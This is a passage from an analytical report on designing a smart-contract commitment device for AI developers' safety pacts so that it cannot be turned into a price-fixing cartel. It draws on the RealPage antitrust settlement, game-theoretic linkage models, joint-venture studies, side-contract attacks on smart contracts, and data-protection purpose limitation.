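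An enclave could serve as the recipient and delete its inputs after each verdict. Schlegel and Sun study such commitments to forget, which let parties share information for one use only. Their results suggest caution, because forgetting can also strengthen sellers. A monopolist that would otherwise lower its prices after its most eager customers have bought may recover its market power if it can credibly forget who they were. Deletion would also remove evidence that a competition authority might need. An encrypted copy that only the authority can open would preserve the evidence, but the information would then not be forgotten.

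### The limits on RealPage's data

The US government has already imposed detailed restrictions of this kind on a commercial algorithm, RealPage's software for recommending rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the official notice of the settlement, includes a complaint alleging that competing landlords gave the company nightly data on their actual rents, lease terms and future occupancy. RealPage allegedly pooled the data and used it to recommend prices to all of them. The company estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for such software.

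RealPage settled the Justice Department's antitrust suit in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported the court's approval in May 2026. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, which separate the data the software uses to recommend a particular rent from the data used to train its models.

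| Data | Restriction | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Used to recommend a rent | Nothing nonpublic from competing landlords | Substitute data from another metropolitan area for properties with too little history, and some surveys from before 30 September 2024 |
| Used to train models | At least 12 months old and not from a lease still in force | Public data |
| Rents used in training | Prohibited | A model that predicts whether a tenant will renew after a rent offer |
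| Location used in training | No finer than the whole country | No finer than a state for three existing models |

The age rule treats lease data at least 16 months old as expired, because most leases last 12 months and only about 7% last longer. The exception for substitute data applies only when a property lacks two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable property to borrow from. Two competing landlords in one area may not use the same substitute.

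Besides restricting data, the settlement bars RealPage from paying landlords to accept a recommendation or requiring them to. If its software lets prices rise above a ceiling, it must also let them fall below the floor by the same percentage. RealPage also can't host discussions of pricing strategies at its users' meetings. These terms limit the company's ability to enforce a price even if it obtains some sensitive data.

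The RealPage judgment lasts seven years but can end after four if the government finds it no longer necessary. RealPage's general counsel must certify compliance every year. A monitor chosen by the government and paid by RealPage serves for three years, a term the government may extend by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview employees and collect documents, and reports annually. The government can also inspect the software's code. A safety device would need much the same access, because a written list of permitted inputs doesn't show what the program receives.

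The government has also applied this approach to RealPage's customers. Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, settled in August 2025, three months before RealPage did, and a judge later approved the agreement, according to Courthouse News. The Justice Department proposed a decree with another landlord, LivCor, in January 2026, and its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) explained one with Willow Bridge that July. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in September the department proposed a decree with Pinnacle that would bar the company from using pricing algorithms that rely on other landlords' sensitive data. Restricting the customers as well makes it harder for them to get the same service from another supplier.

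The most detailed criticism came from the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that favours strong enforcement. It objected that the settlement restricts how RealPage uses landlords' data but mostly lets it keep collecting them. A landlord may also gather information about its competitors and enter it into the software. RealPage can't pass that information to other landlords, but the institute read the settlement as letting the software use it. It worried that in a market with few landlords this exception could defeat the rule.

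The institute also found a serious ambiguity in the ban, which covers data from properties "unaffiliated" with a "subject property". If the subject property is the one whose rent the software is calculating, the software cannot use any other owner's data. If it means any property that uses the software, RealPage could still draw on all its customers' data. The institute thinks the first reading is probably right but expects RealPage to favour whichever suits it. A designer of a safety device should expect firms to do the same, and should define each permitted input by the exact sensor or document it comes from.

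A deeper objection is that competitors can align their prices without private data. In the American Antitrust Institute's example, the software recommends an arbitrary increase of 20% to every landlord. Each knows that the others have probably received the same advice, so each can safely raise rents by 10%. Common Dreams quoted Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project as saying, "Fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing!" *Rent Price Fixing?* (2025), by the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin, took a similar view of the settlement's effect and told landlords that they could carry on mostly as usual.

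The Justice Department disagrees, and told the court that the settlement fully resolves its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). Recent court rulings give some support to its focus on data. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a case about casino hotels that allegedly fed private prices and occupancy figures into shared software, while another had rejected a similar case the year before. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' nonpublic data. But that is a test for legal liability and doesn't establish that rents will fall once the pooling stops. The institute asked the government to keep tracking rents and reopen the case if they stay too high.

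The objection about common recommendations matters less for a safety device that never recommends a price, but the objection about data collection matters more, because data held for one purpose can be used for another as soon as someone changes the rules. RealPage could at least argue that its product needs information about the rental market. A device that checks whether a training run stayed below a limit doesn't need market data, so its designer can forbid collecting it and have the monitor treat any price or customer record found in the system as a breach.

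## Penalties, exit rights and the threat to withdraw

A device that never receives prices or sales can't detect when a firm has undercut its rivals. But the rivals can, and if one of them may end the safety pact at any time, it can threaten to do so unless the others keep their prices up. This tactic, called linkage, works even if the pact contains only safety terms, because the firms never have to write the price down.

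### How a safety pact can support a price

Linkage depends on what firms expect to lose later, so the model has to let them interact repeatedly. The discount factor, δ, is the value to a firm today of one unit of profit next period. It reflects both impatience and doubt about whether the business will last. If a firm values next year's profit at 90% of this year's and sees a 60% chance that its market will still exist in the same form, its δ is 0.54.

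Suppose two AI developers have privately agreed to keep prices high, and each earns 10 a period while both comply. A firm that undercuts the other earns 18 for one period. After that they compete for good and earn 4 each. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, calls this permanent response the "grim trigger" strategy. Cheating therefore gains a firm 8 now (18 instead of 10) and costs it 6 in every later period (4 instead of 10). A loss of 6 a period, starting next period, is worth 6δ/(1 − δ) today, so the firms keep to the price only if

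8 ≤ 6δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 8/14, or about 0.57.

At a δ of 0.5 the future loss is worth only 6, so both firms cheat.

Now add a safety pact that is worth 6 a period to each firm and that either may end. The firms let each other know that a price cut will end both agreements. Cheating on price still gains 8, but it now costs 12 a period, and the condition becomes

8 ≤ 12δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 8/20, or 0.40.

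At a δ of 0.5 the future loss is now worth 12, so the price pact holds, but only because it is linked to the safety pact. If the safety pact is worth *s* a period, the threshold for δ is 8/(14 + *s*). A safety pact worth 20 would lower it to about 0.24, so a safety pact is more useful to a cartel when the firms value it more.

This applies a result from *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990), which shows when firms that meet in several markets can collude more easily. Such firms can respond to cheating in one market by ending cooperation in all of them. Cheating is then deterred if the loss from ending cooperation exceeds the gain from cheating, both totalled across all the markets, so a market where cooperation is easy can support one where it is hard. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) extends the model to firms that collude by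 staying out of each other's territories, so the linked promise need not be about prices.

Neubauer (1999) points out that linking has no effect in the basic model if the firms and markets are all the same, because no market has spare enforcement power. For example, if breaking the safety limit also gained a firm 8, the firm could cheat on both agreements at once, gain 16 once and then lose 12 in each later period, and the threshold would go back to 8/14.

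Unfortunately, a good commitment device creates this spare enforcement power. Suppose that breaking the safety limit would gain a firm 5 and that δ is 0.5. Without a device, the safety pact holds on its own, because a firm would lose 6 if the pact ended. The pact can't also support the price, because a firm that cheats on both gains 13 and loses 12. If a deposit makes breaking the safety limit unprofitable, a firm can gain only the 8 from cheating on price, and the threat to end the safety pact is enough to deter that.

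In this example, linkage lets firms with a δ between 0.40 and 0.57 keep prices up when they otherwise couldn't. More patient firms don't need it, and it isn't enough for less patient ones.

Linkage also puts the safety pact at risk. If a surge in demand raises the profit from cheating to 24, the gain is 14, which exceeds the loss of 12. A careful cartel would lower its price during the surge to make cheating less tempting, but if it misjudges this, a price dispute would end the safety pact. Dorner notes that harsh punishment is bad for both firms if somebody cheats anyway, and here it would harm the public too.

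### Evidence that permitted cooperation affects prices

The closest evidence comes from research joint ventures, in which companies legally do research together. In the US, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 encourages them. If a venture registers with the Justice Department and the FTC, courts judge it under the rule of reason instead of treating it as automatically illegal, and it is exempt from triple damages. AI developers have asked for something similar.

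Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, started with all 785 ventures registered between 1985 and 1999 and matched 1,013 of the participating companies to financial records. They had no data on prices, so they looked at market shares. The members' share falls if they collude, because they sell less while outside firms sell more, and rises if the venture only makes them more efficient. They controlled for each firm's earlier share and research spending, and used past patents and company size to account for firms choosing whether to join.

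| Participation | Average share of direct competitors the firm met | Change in market share over three years, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | – | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Ventures without competitors | None | +3.4 |
| Ventures with competitors | 15% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Small network of competitors | 2% | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Medium network | 9% | −0.9 (significant at the 10% level) |
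| Large network | 39% | −2.8 (significant at the 5% level) |

Ventures thus had no detectable effect on average, but firms that met many of their competitors through them lost 2.8 points of market share, a substantial loss given that firms in large networks had an average share of 16%. Duso and colleagues estimate that networks become a problem once they include about 18% of a firm's direct competitors, and 198 of the 678 firms in ventures with competitors passed that level at some point. A safety pact among the leading AI developers would be well above it.

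That comparison is rough, because most of these ventures aimed to cut production costs and the 18% estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Market share is also indirect evidence of collusion. Members of large networks might lose share because the networks are hard to manage, although Duso and colleagues found that firms in larger networks of non-competitors gained share, which counts against that explanation. They also cite a study of the semiconductor industry by Gugler and Siebert, in which ventures raised members' share by about half a percentage point, and one by Helland and Goeree, which found that fewer firms joined ventures after the US strengthened its leniency programme in 1993, as we would expect if some firms had used ventures to collude.

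Laboratory experiments can measure prices directly. Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, put 114 students into 57 anonymous pairs of competing sellers. The students set prices for 35 rounds and, every five rounds, chose how much to spend on research that lowered costs. Some pairs could sign binding contracts about research spending, but no pair could talk or make agreements about prices. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises joint profit, pairs without the contract option averaged about 0.2. Pairs with the option averaged between 0.41 and 0.49 in rounds when they had a research contract, depending on how much one seller's research also helped the other. In rounds when they had no contract, they averaged between −0.03 and 0.12.

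The pairs chose whether to sign, so more cooperative people may have both signed contracts and kept prices high. But 20 pairs had contracts in some rounds and not in others, and their prices were significantly higher with a contract. Pairs that failed to agree on research ended each five-round block with lower prices than pairs that never had the option. Suetens suggests that they may have been punishing each other for the failure, which would be a simple form of linkage.

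The most recent experiment had more mixed results. In *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* (Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues, 2024), students competed in one market and then in another, and some groups could make binding price agreements in the first. When pairs met only once before changing partners, these agreements raised the share of second-market prices above the minimum from 40% to 63%. The agreements had no significant effect overall in groups of three, or in pairs that stayed together. The effect in one-off pairs disappeared if the agreements weren't binding or if the students faced a different rival in the second market.

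The result for groups of three is reassuring for an industry with several leading developers, but the higher prices in one-off pairs are worrying. Those students had little reason to fear retaliation in a later round, so Hinloopen and colleagues attribute the higher prices to reciprocity (people return a favour even when they gain nothing by it). If executives who cooperate on safety come to trust each other and therefore compete less fiercely, rules about penalties or exit will not prevent it.

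In *Do buyer groups facilitate collusion?*, Normann, Rösch and Schultz (2015) studied groups of three firms that could lawfully buy their supplies together. In theory, a threat to dissolve the group or expel a member can support collusion. According to Hinloopen and colleagues, firms in the experiment colluded this way only when the group could exclude members. They also describe an experiment by Laferrière and co-authors in which people played two repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the same partner. Playing two games didn't increase cooperation on average, but players tended to cooperate in both or defect in both. This suggests that a price war could lead firms to break a safety pact, even if they never planned a cartel.

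### Who can set off the penalty

In the example with a δ of 0.5, cheating on price gains 8 and loses 6, so the price pact falls only 2 short of holding by itself. A loss in the next period counts for half, so the power to impose a one-time loss of 4 on a rival makes up the difference. Ending the safety pact easily imposes that much. A complaint that forfeits the rival's deposit without proof, an inspection that stops its training run, or a vote to expel it might also be enough.

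The most useful remedy is to let only a measured breach trigger the penalty. In the template described earlier, that means a tester's report and a missing safeguard certificate. A rival's complaint changes neither, so threatening to complain gives the rival no leverage. The drawback is that the device can't respond to dangers nobody has learned to measure. A developer with good evidence that a rival's agents are cooperating in some new and dangerous way can't use it to trigger the penalty.

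The developer could send that evidence to the tester, who would decide whether to inspect. But an inspection that delays a product by a month may itself cost the rival more than 4. The tester should therefore be free to refuse requests, inspect without stopping work where possible, and carry out most inspections on a random schedule that no party controls. Given what Normann and colleagues found, expulsion should depend on a measured breach rather than the members' votes.

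**Who receives a forfeited deposit** affects how the mechanism can be abused. If the other firm receives it, that firm profits from a false accusation and has a reason to influence the tester. A cartel could also use the payment to compensate members that sold less than their quota. A member that sold more than its quota could deliberately exceed the safety limit and forfeit 5 to one that sold less, and the records would show an ordinary penalty. Paying the money to the public treasury prevents both abuses, but it leaves a firm that lost business to a rival's breach without compensation unless it can sue separately. The tester should not receive the money, because it would then profit from finding breaches.

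A penalty can also be proportionate to the breach, so that a small overrun costs part of the deposit but doesn't end the pact. If instead any reported breach ends the pact, and measurement errors cause false reports in 5% of periods, the pact will last only 20 periods on average even if everyone complies. Proportionate penalties also limit the damage someone can do by misusing the trigger.

But a penalty large enough to enforce a safety limit is sometimes also large enough to support a cartel. If breaking the safety limit gains a firm 3, and the device is 50 percentage points more likely to punish a firm that breaks the limit than one that complies, the deposit has to exceed 6, which is more than the 4 that would support the price pact. A smaller deposit would weaken the safety term, so protection against collusion has to come mainly from control over what triggers the penalty.

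Even without a right to leave, a firm could threaten to punish a rival's price cut by deliberately breaking the safety limit. A larger deposit helps by making this threat less credible, because carrying it out would cost the firm its own deposit.

### Leaving a mistaken rule

The simplest way to prevent threats to leave is to forbid leaving, but this could lock the parties into a mistaken rule. A test might turn out to measure a harmless skill, or a limit might stop a developer from training the model it needs to defend its customers against a new kind of attack. Developers would also be less willing to sign a pact they couldn't leave, and those that did sign might insist on weaker limits.

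A notice period is a compromise that doesn't require anyone to judge a firm's reasons for withdrawing. The safety pact continues during the notice period, so the threatened loss arrives later and counts for less. The table uses the earlier payoffs and assumes that rivals still respond to a price cut in the next period.

| Notice before a firm can leave | Lowest δ at which the price pact holds |
|---|---|
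| None | 0.40 |
| 1 period | 0.47 |
| 2 periods | 0.51 |
| 4 periods | 0.55 |
| Leaving forbidden | 0.57 |

Requiring two periods' notice before withdrawal removes about two-thirds of the help that linkage gives the cartel. But if rivals take three months to detect and answer a price cut, the notice lasts six months, which is a long time to obey a rule that prevents an urgent defence.

Fixed expiry dates have a similar effect. A firm that can't leave before the pact expires can still threaten not to renew it, and the threat grows stronger as the expiry date approaches. Automatic renewal would remove that threat, but it would also make a bad rule last longer.

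Alternatively, the pact could allow exit only on stated safety grounds, such as proof that the test is invalid or that the tester has missed its deadline. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a loose precedent. It lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if the state decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must describe those events, but no one else has to accept its reasons. North Korea announced its withdrawal under this clause in 2003. If the pact likewise let each AI developer decide whether its own grounds were met, it would do little to restrict linkage, because a firm angry about a price cut could find some safety reason to leave.

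A neutral reviewer would make it harder for a firm to leave on a pretext, but could be slow, or could share the mistakes of the people who wrote the rule. To limit delay, the firm could be allowed to leave at the end of the ordinary notice period if the reviewer hasn't decided within, say, 30 days. In an emergency, a public authority could suspend the term for everyone, which would correct the mistake without helping any one firm threaten to withdraw. The reviewer should also compare the date of each exit request with public price changes. If a firm reports a flaw in a safety test the week after a rival cuts its prices, it may be right about the test, but the reviewer should ask about the timing.

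### When the parties agree to release each other

These rules restrict what one party can do alone. But the parties to a contract can usually change or cancel it together, and this affects a safety pact and a cartel differently.

Two developers who have agreed to a safety limit may both want to drop it because a new technique has made larger models far more profitable. If they can cancel the agreement by signing a release, the agreement protects the public only while they still want it. A public authority should therefore have to sign the release too.

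Preventing the firms from jointly cancelling the pact matters more when penalties go to a third party. A firm that has broken the limit and owes 10 to the treasury could offer its rival 4 to cancel the pact before the payment goes through. The firm would save 6, the rival would gain 4, and the treasury would get nothing. If the 10 were due to the rival instead, the two firms would have no joint gain from cancelling, because the money would only move between them. A smart contract can block the deal by making the payment automatically, as long as the parties don't hold a key that lets them stop it.

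Renegotiation can also weaken linkage. After a price cut, ending the safety pact costs each firm 6 a period, including the firm that carries out the threat. Both would do better to forgive the cut and keep the pact, and if they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters anyone. People don't always act this way, and Suetens's pairs may have punished each other at their own expense. Still, a designer should avoid making the threat more believable, for example by making every exit permanent.

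It should therefore be easy to restart a safety pact on terms that the reviewer has already approved. If the firms always restore the safety pact after one period, the lowest δ at which the price pact holds rises from 0.40 to about 0.46. Any new or tighter term would still need review, since it might restrict output.

Joint release with the authority's consent also gives firms a quick way out of a rule that everyone considers mistaken. It doesn't help a single firm whose rivals profit from the mistake. For example, if a compute cap protects the leading companies from a newcomer, they have no reason to release it, so the newcomer needs a right to leave without their consent. Requiring notice and a review of the firm's safety grounds for leaving makes that right less useful to a cartel. The right seems worth having even though it still gives a cartel some help.

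## Agreements made outside the device

The restrictions on terms, penalties and exit apply only inside the safety device. The same companies can deploy a second smart contract with no approved templates and no public authority. If that contract reads the safety device's public record and pays or fines the companies based on it, it wraps the device and can enforce terms that the device would reject.

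Suppose the device publishes the date on which each developer books a dangerous-capability test. The device would reject the term "nobody releases a model before June". But without changing the device's code, four developers can each pay a deposit into an ordinary smart contract that reads the published bookings and takes the deposit of anyone who books before April. Any deposit larger than the profit from launching early will keep them from doing so.

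The idea dates back to at least 2015, when the Ethereum Foundation's *On anti pre revelation games* described voters who want to assure others that they won't change their votes. They lock money in a contract that returns it only if nobody can prove from the blockchain that the vote changed.

Wrapping the device in a side contract can also undo a safety penalty. If a developer that exceeds the limit forfeits 10 to its rival, the side contract can require the rival to return the 10. Two developers that both want to drop the limit can then do so without the authority's consent. Penalties paid to the treasury prevent this, because the rival never receives the money and would have to reimburse the developer from its own funds.

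### One contract to break collusion and another to restore it

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017) worked out a full example of wrapping in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*. A client pays two cloud companies to run the same computation and compares their answers. The companies can cheat by agreeing on a plausible wrong answer, which saves them both the work.

The client defends itself with the Prisoner's contract. The figures are illustrative but meet the paper's conditions. The client pays each company 10 for a computation that costs 6 to run, and each company leaves a deposit of 40. If the answers differ, a trusted arbiter repeats the computation for a fee of 25. A company that cheated loses its deposit. The deposit covers the arbiter's fee, and the remaining 15 goes to the honest company.

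The companies can respond with the Colluder's contract. One company, the leader, offers the other, the follower, a bribe of 4 to send the agreed wrong answer. If the follower accepts, each also deposits 60, and a company that breaks the deal loses its deposit to the other. Then each submits its answer without seeing the other's. Once the client's contract has settled, the Colluder's contract reads the answers recorded there and pays out.

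| Answers sent | Payoffs under the Prisoner's contract alone (leader, follower) | Payoffs with the Colluder's contract added (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Both the agreed wrong answer | 10, 10 | 6, 14 |
| Leader wrong, follower correct | −40, 19 | 20, −41 |
| Leader correct, follower wrong | 19, −40 | −45, 24 |

Under the client's contract alone (the Prisoner's contract), a correct answer is each company's better choice whatever the other does. The Colluder's contract makes cheating the better choice, so both companies cheat. To do this, they needed only to read the results of the client's contract, which has no bug, and post deposits large enough to outweigh its rewards (here, above 55).

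The client could offer a bigger reward for honesty, but the companies could then raise their deposits, and this could continue indefinitely. Dong and colleagues avoid this loop with a third contract, the Traitor's contract, which pays a company to report the collusion while appearing to go along with it. The follower must wait until the leader has signed the Colluder's contract, then report to the client and sign the Traitor's contract before signing the Colluder's contract itself. It sends the wrong answer to the first contract, so it keeps its collusion deposit, and the correct answer to the Traitor's contract. The client then calls in the arbiter, refunds the follower's loss and pays it a reward.

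In this example, the follower earns 23 by reporting collusion and 14 by colluding quietly, while a leader who is reported loses 44. Any leader can foresee this, so nobody proposes collusion and both companies do the work. A company that files a false report loses 25.

Dong and colleagues argue that another counter-contract would be pointless, because once the arbiter steps in, a company's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. But their proof covers only the Colluder's contract as they wrote it. Anyone can see on the blockchain when the arbiter has been called, so a harsher contract could destroy both deposits whenever that happens. The follower would then end up with −41 if it reported, so it would keep quiet. The client could respond by calling the arbiter on a random one in ten jobs, at an average cost of 2.5 per job. Under the harsher contract, both companies would then earn less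 by colluding than by working honestly.

On Ethereum in 2017, the Prisoner's contract cost only $0.65 to run without a dispute, and the Colluder's contract cost $0.42. The defence also depends on an arbiter who can find the right answer by repeating a calculation, but no arbiter can use that method to find the price four AI developers would have charged if they had competed.

A competition authority can still use the method, because it has other evidence and can pay informants. The US Justice Department started offering rewards to antitrust whistleblowers in July 2025 and announced its first award, of $1 million, six months later. According to Axinn's *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter, 2026 Edition* (2026), the acting head of the department's antitrust division said investigations without a whistleblower were becoming "a rarity". Awards are only for reporting conduct that affects the US Postal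 Service, a requirement Axinn considers easy to meet. A safety pact could include a reward, without such a condition, for any employee or company that reveals a side agreement.

### Agreements that survive outside commitments

Landis and Schwartzbach study the general question of whether a pact is safe from side contracts. They define an absolute commitment as an irrevocable promise that can depend on what the other players have promised. They call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments, in any order.

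One example is a game that isn't resilient. The first player has a coin and may hand it over, and the second player can then destroy them both. Ordinarily the first player keeps the coin, because the second player wouldn't carry out a threat to do so. But if the second player can first deploy a program that destroys them both unless it receives the coin, the first player hands it over.

A developer could use the same method to help tie the safety pact to a price, by threatening to end the pact by withdrawing if its rival cuts prices. The threat is weak if leaving would cost the developer 6 in future profits. To make it credible, the developer can lock 10 in a contract and forfeit that sum if the rival cuts prices and no notice of withdrawal then appears on the device's record. Forgiving the price cut would then cost 10 and leaving would cost 6, so the developer would leave. Keeping withdrawal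 notices confidential until they take effect would deprive the contract of timely evidence.

Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game which is resilient when a given number of players can commit stays resilient when fewer can, so a designer only has to check the case in which every party can use outside contracts. That check is hard for a pact with more than two parties. The proof also implies that once one player has a successful attack, letting another player commit last can't undo it. In one of their three-player examples, the third player can defeat a threat only by committing before the other two. An authority that wants to reward informants should therefore announce the reward before the companies sign anything.

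### Making a vote impossible to prove

The main technical defence against wrapping comes from voting. A voting system is receipt-free if voters can't prove to anyone else how they voted, which denies vote buyers the evidence they want that a voter delivered. *Vote buying resistant blockchain* credits the idea to Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra. Receipt-freeness is stronger than a secret ballot, which hides votes from observers but may still let a willing voter reveal one.

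Organisations that run on blockchains need this protection because their members usually vote in public, with one vote per token. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on such organisations, describes smart contracts that buy votes, including one called Paladin Lending. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues) values the market for votes in Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, at more than $250 million. It also reports that a service called LobbyFi controls 8% to 14% of the votes on major proposals in Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. People in these markets already pay for conduct that another system records, and a wrapping contract would likewise pay for conduct that a safety device records.

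In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a receipt-free system in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*. Each voter registers a key, a secret number used to sign messages, and sends encrypted votes to an operator over the blockchain. A voter can replace the key by sending another encrypted message, after which the operator ignores anything signed with the old one. At the end, the operator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it processed every message correctly.

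Suppose a voter shows a buyer an encrypted vote for option A and proves what it contains. The buyer still can't tell whether the voter had already replaced the key, which would make that vote worthless. Selling the key is risky for the voter, because anyone who has it can take the voter's registration deposit.

The operator can see everything, so the protection against vote buying depends on the operator's honesty. But WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues note in *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure*, a specification for such a system, that even a dishonest operator can't censor votes or change the result. Protected hardware could still enable vote buying. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) describes a prototype in which such hardware controls a voter's key, so a buyer can be sure how the voter will use it.

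### Proof for an inspector but not for a rival

A safety pact seems to need proof of each developer's conduct, which a receipt-free system is designed to prevent. Each developer complies because it believes the others do, so somebody must be able to prove a breach. If developers can prove their conduct to each other, they can also use that proof to enforce a cartel's contract.

But Buterin's operator already comes close to what a safety device needs, because it learns every vote while everyone else learns only a verified result. The safety inspector suggested earlier, which passes only verdicts to the developers, could likewise prove that each verdict follows from the evidence. So proof can go to an inspector but not to a rival's contract, as long as a few conditions hold.

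The verdict on whether a firm has complied with the capability limit must not depend on how hard the firm competes. Otherwise, a separate contract between firms could use the verdict to punish price cuts. As long as this condition holds, the verdict can stay public while the inspector keeps records of each firm's computing use and test bookings confidential.

A published total can also reveal an individual's contribution to it. Breckenridge and colleagues give the example of a voter with 1.2 votes in a group where everyone else has exactly one. If the published total for "no" ends in .2, everyone knows how that voter voted. They tested 3,844 real votes in 31 organisations and found that exact totals would often have exposed individual choices even if the ballots had been secret. In a test on 2,503 proposals, adding random noise to the totals without changing the winner made buying an outcome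 about 3.5 times as expensive on average. An inspector who has to publish an industry total could add noise too, but with only four developers, hiding any one developer's figure would probably take a lot of noise.

The mechanism must also stop a developer from passing on its own evidence. If the tester signs a detailed report, the developer can show it to the cartel. The tester could instead give each developer equally convincing reports for every possible result and tell it privately which one is true. A cartel would then learn nothing from seeing a report, but neither would customers or insurers with a good reason to ask, so they would have to rely on the public verdict. No form of report can fully prevent a developer from letting a rival install a secure enclave that receives the tester's messages directly.

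The inspector is then the obvious target for a bribe. *SoK* points out that delegates who vote with other people's tokens could be much cheaper to bribe than the owners, because they don't bear the loss if the attack succeeds. A salaried inspector is in the same position. Dividing the job among several inspectors, so that none of them can read the data alone, would help. But The Defiant reports that a voting protocol of this kind can so far only add up votes, because more complex calculations cost too much. That might be enough to count the developers that failed a test, but not to run the test.

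An election can also keep votes secret because they are recorded only on the ballot, but a safety device cannot hide prices that AI developers advertise. A cartel's contract can take those prices from a website through an oracle, whether or not a safety device exists.

### Is it futile to restrict one device?

Some would conclude from this that restricting a safety device is pointless, because companies that want to fix a price will use a general-purpose commitment device instead, and a narrow language only makes it harder to write safety terms. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) notes that people already use general-purpose devices with millions to billions of dollars at stake. Anyone can deploy a contract like the Colluder's contract for a small fee.

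The opposing view is that a safety device would help a cartel by adding to the tools it already has, most importantly by providing trusted measurement. Catalini and Tucker (2018) observe in *Antitrust and Costless Verification* that blockchains make digital information cheaper to verify, but not offline facts. In their example, a ledger can protect the records of a system that tracks newborn babies but can't show that the right baby is wearing the tag. Similarly, a smart contract can't be used to check whether a developer gave a large customer a secret discount or is about to launch a model, but an inspector with access to the developer's data centres might be able to find out.

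Large safety deposits could also help secure a cartel agreement. Dong and colleagues note that a company with many contracts would need a large cash reserve to cover all its deposits. If a developer could pledge the eventual refund of its safety deposit to a cartel's contract, the same money would secure both agreements. The device can make this harder by refusing to recognise such pledges and returning the money only to the company's ordinary account, although the company could still promise to pass it on.

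A safety pact also gives competitors a lawful reason to meet regularly. Catalini and Tucker raise the same concern about industry groups that build shared blockchains. They counted 40 such groups formed within six months.

The history of cartels supports the second view, though the evidence here is a few cases, not a survey. In the 1990s, five producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, agreed on prices and sales quotas. They met regularly, using a trade association as cover, and reported their sales to one another. A producer that sold more than its quota was supposed to buy from those that had sold less, but the cartel had no automatic deposit to enforce this. It ended in 1995, when the FBI searched the offices of one producer, Archer Daniels Midland, after an executive there had secretly recorded meetings for investigators.

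Recent cartel cases also involve shared institutions and information. According to Mondaq's *Global Cartel Fines Surge To Highest Level Since 2021*, the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association in 2025 for agreements about recycling old vehicles. The same year, the Italian authority fined seven oil companies about $1.1 billion, claiming that a trade newspaper strengthened their cartel by regularly publishing the exact value of a fuel component. Greenberg Traurig's *Competition Currents* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which food companies allege that sugar producers exchanged information on prices and supplies through two other firms. That allegation is still unproven, and these examples don't include cartels that went undetected.

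Evidence on why cartels end is harder to interpret, because Schrepel's figures for the share that end through internal breakdown range from 12% to about half. Even if the higher figure is right and automatic punishment would keep many more cartels together, cartels can already get such punishment from general-purpose smart contracts.

A limited search of enforcement news up to November 2026 found no documented smart-contract cartel. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), which covers the third quarter, highlights pricing software and bid rigging. The absence of a known case is only weak evidence that none exists, because a contract between pseudonymous accounts would be hard to recognise. But the tools have been available and cheap for more than a decade, and vote buyers have used them openly. One plausible explanation is that cartels have more trouble getting reliable facts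 to feed into the contracts than getting the contracts themselves.

Even if developers can make other agreements outside the device, restricting it is worthwhile, mainly to limit what it reveals and whom it brings together. Limiting the commitments the device can express adds less protection when the parties can write whatever they like elsewhere, but it still keeps the device's own deposits from being used to enforce a price. The argument that restrictions are futile is strongest for published subscription prices, which a cartel can monitor without help, and weakest for secret discounts and release plans. The inspector should therefore withhold records of these discounts and plans from the other developers, even when the records seem harmless. Safety meetings should include engineers but not sales staff, and someone from the public authority should be in the room.

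## Keeping the purpose fixed: what data protection has learned

A device may start with only safety terms and acquire market terms later. Its members might ask for one more data field, or one more use of the existing records, and each request can look reasonable by itself. This gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose is called function creep. European data protection law has tried to prevent it for decades, with mixed success.

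### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the EU's main law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 5(1)(b) sets out the rule of purpose limitation, under which an organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) divides this rule into purpose specification, which means stating the purpose in advance, and compatible use, which means staying close to that purpose afterwards.

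Staying close to a purpose means little if the purpose is vague. "Safety" would be too vague for a commitment device, because AI developers could defend almost any restriction on themselves as a safety measure. A reviewer could compare a new use with a more specific purpose, such as "to stop anyone from training a model that can break into computers unaided, unless the model has a safeguard certificate."

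The GDPR allows some new uses of personal data. Under Article 6(4), the organisation judges whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one by considering the link between them, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. The Law Society of Ireland's *Subjects’ data and GDPR* describes a case in which an employer used security-camera footage in disciplinary proceedings. The court treated discipline as a different purpose from security, so it had to consider whether the two were compatible.

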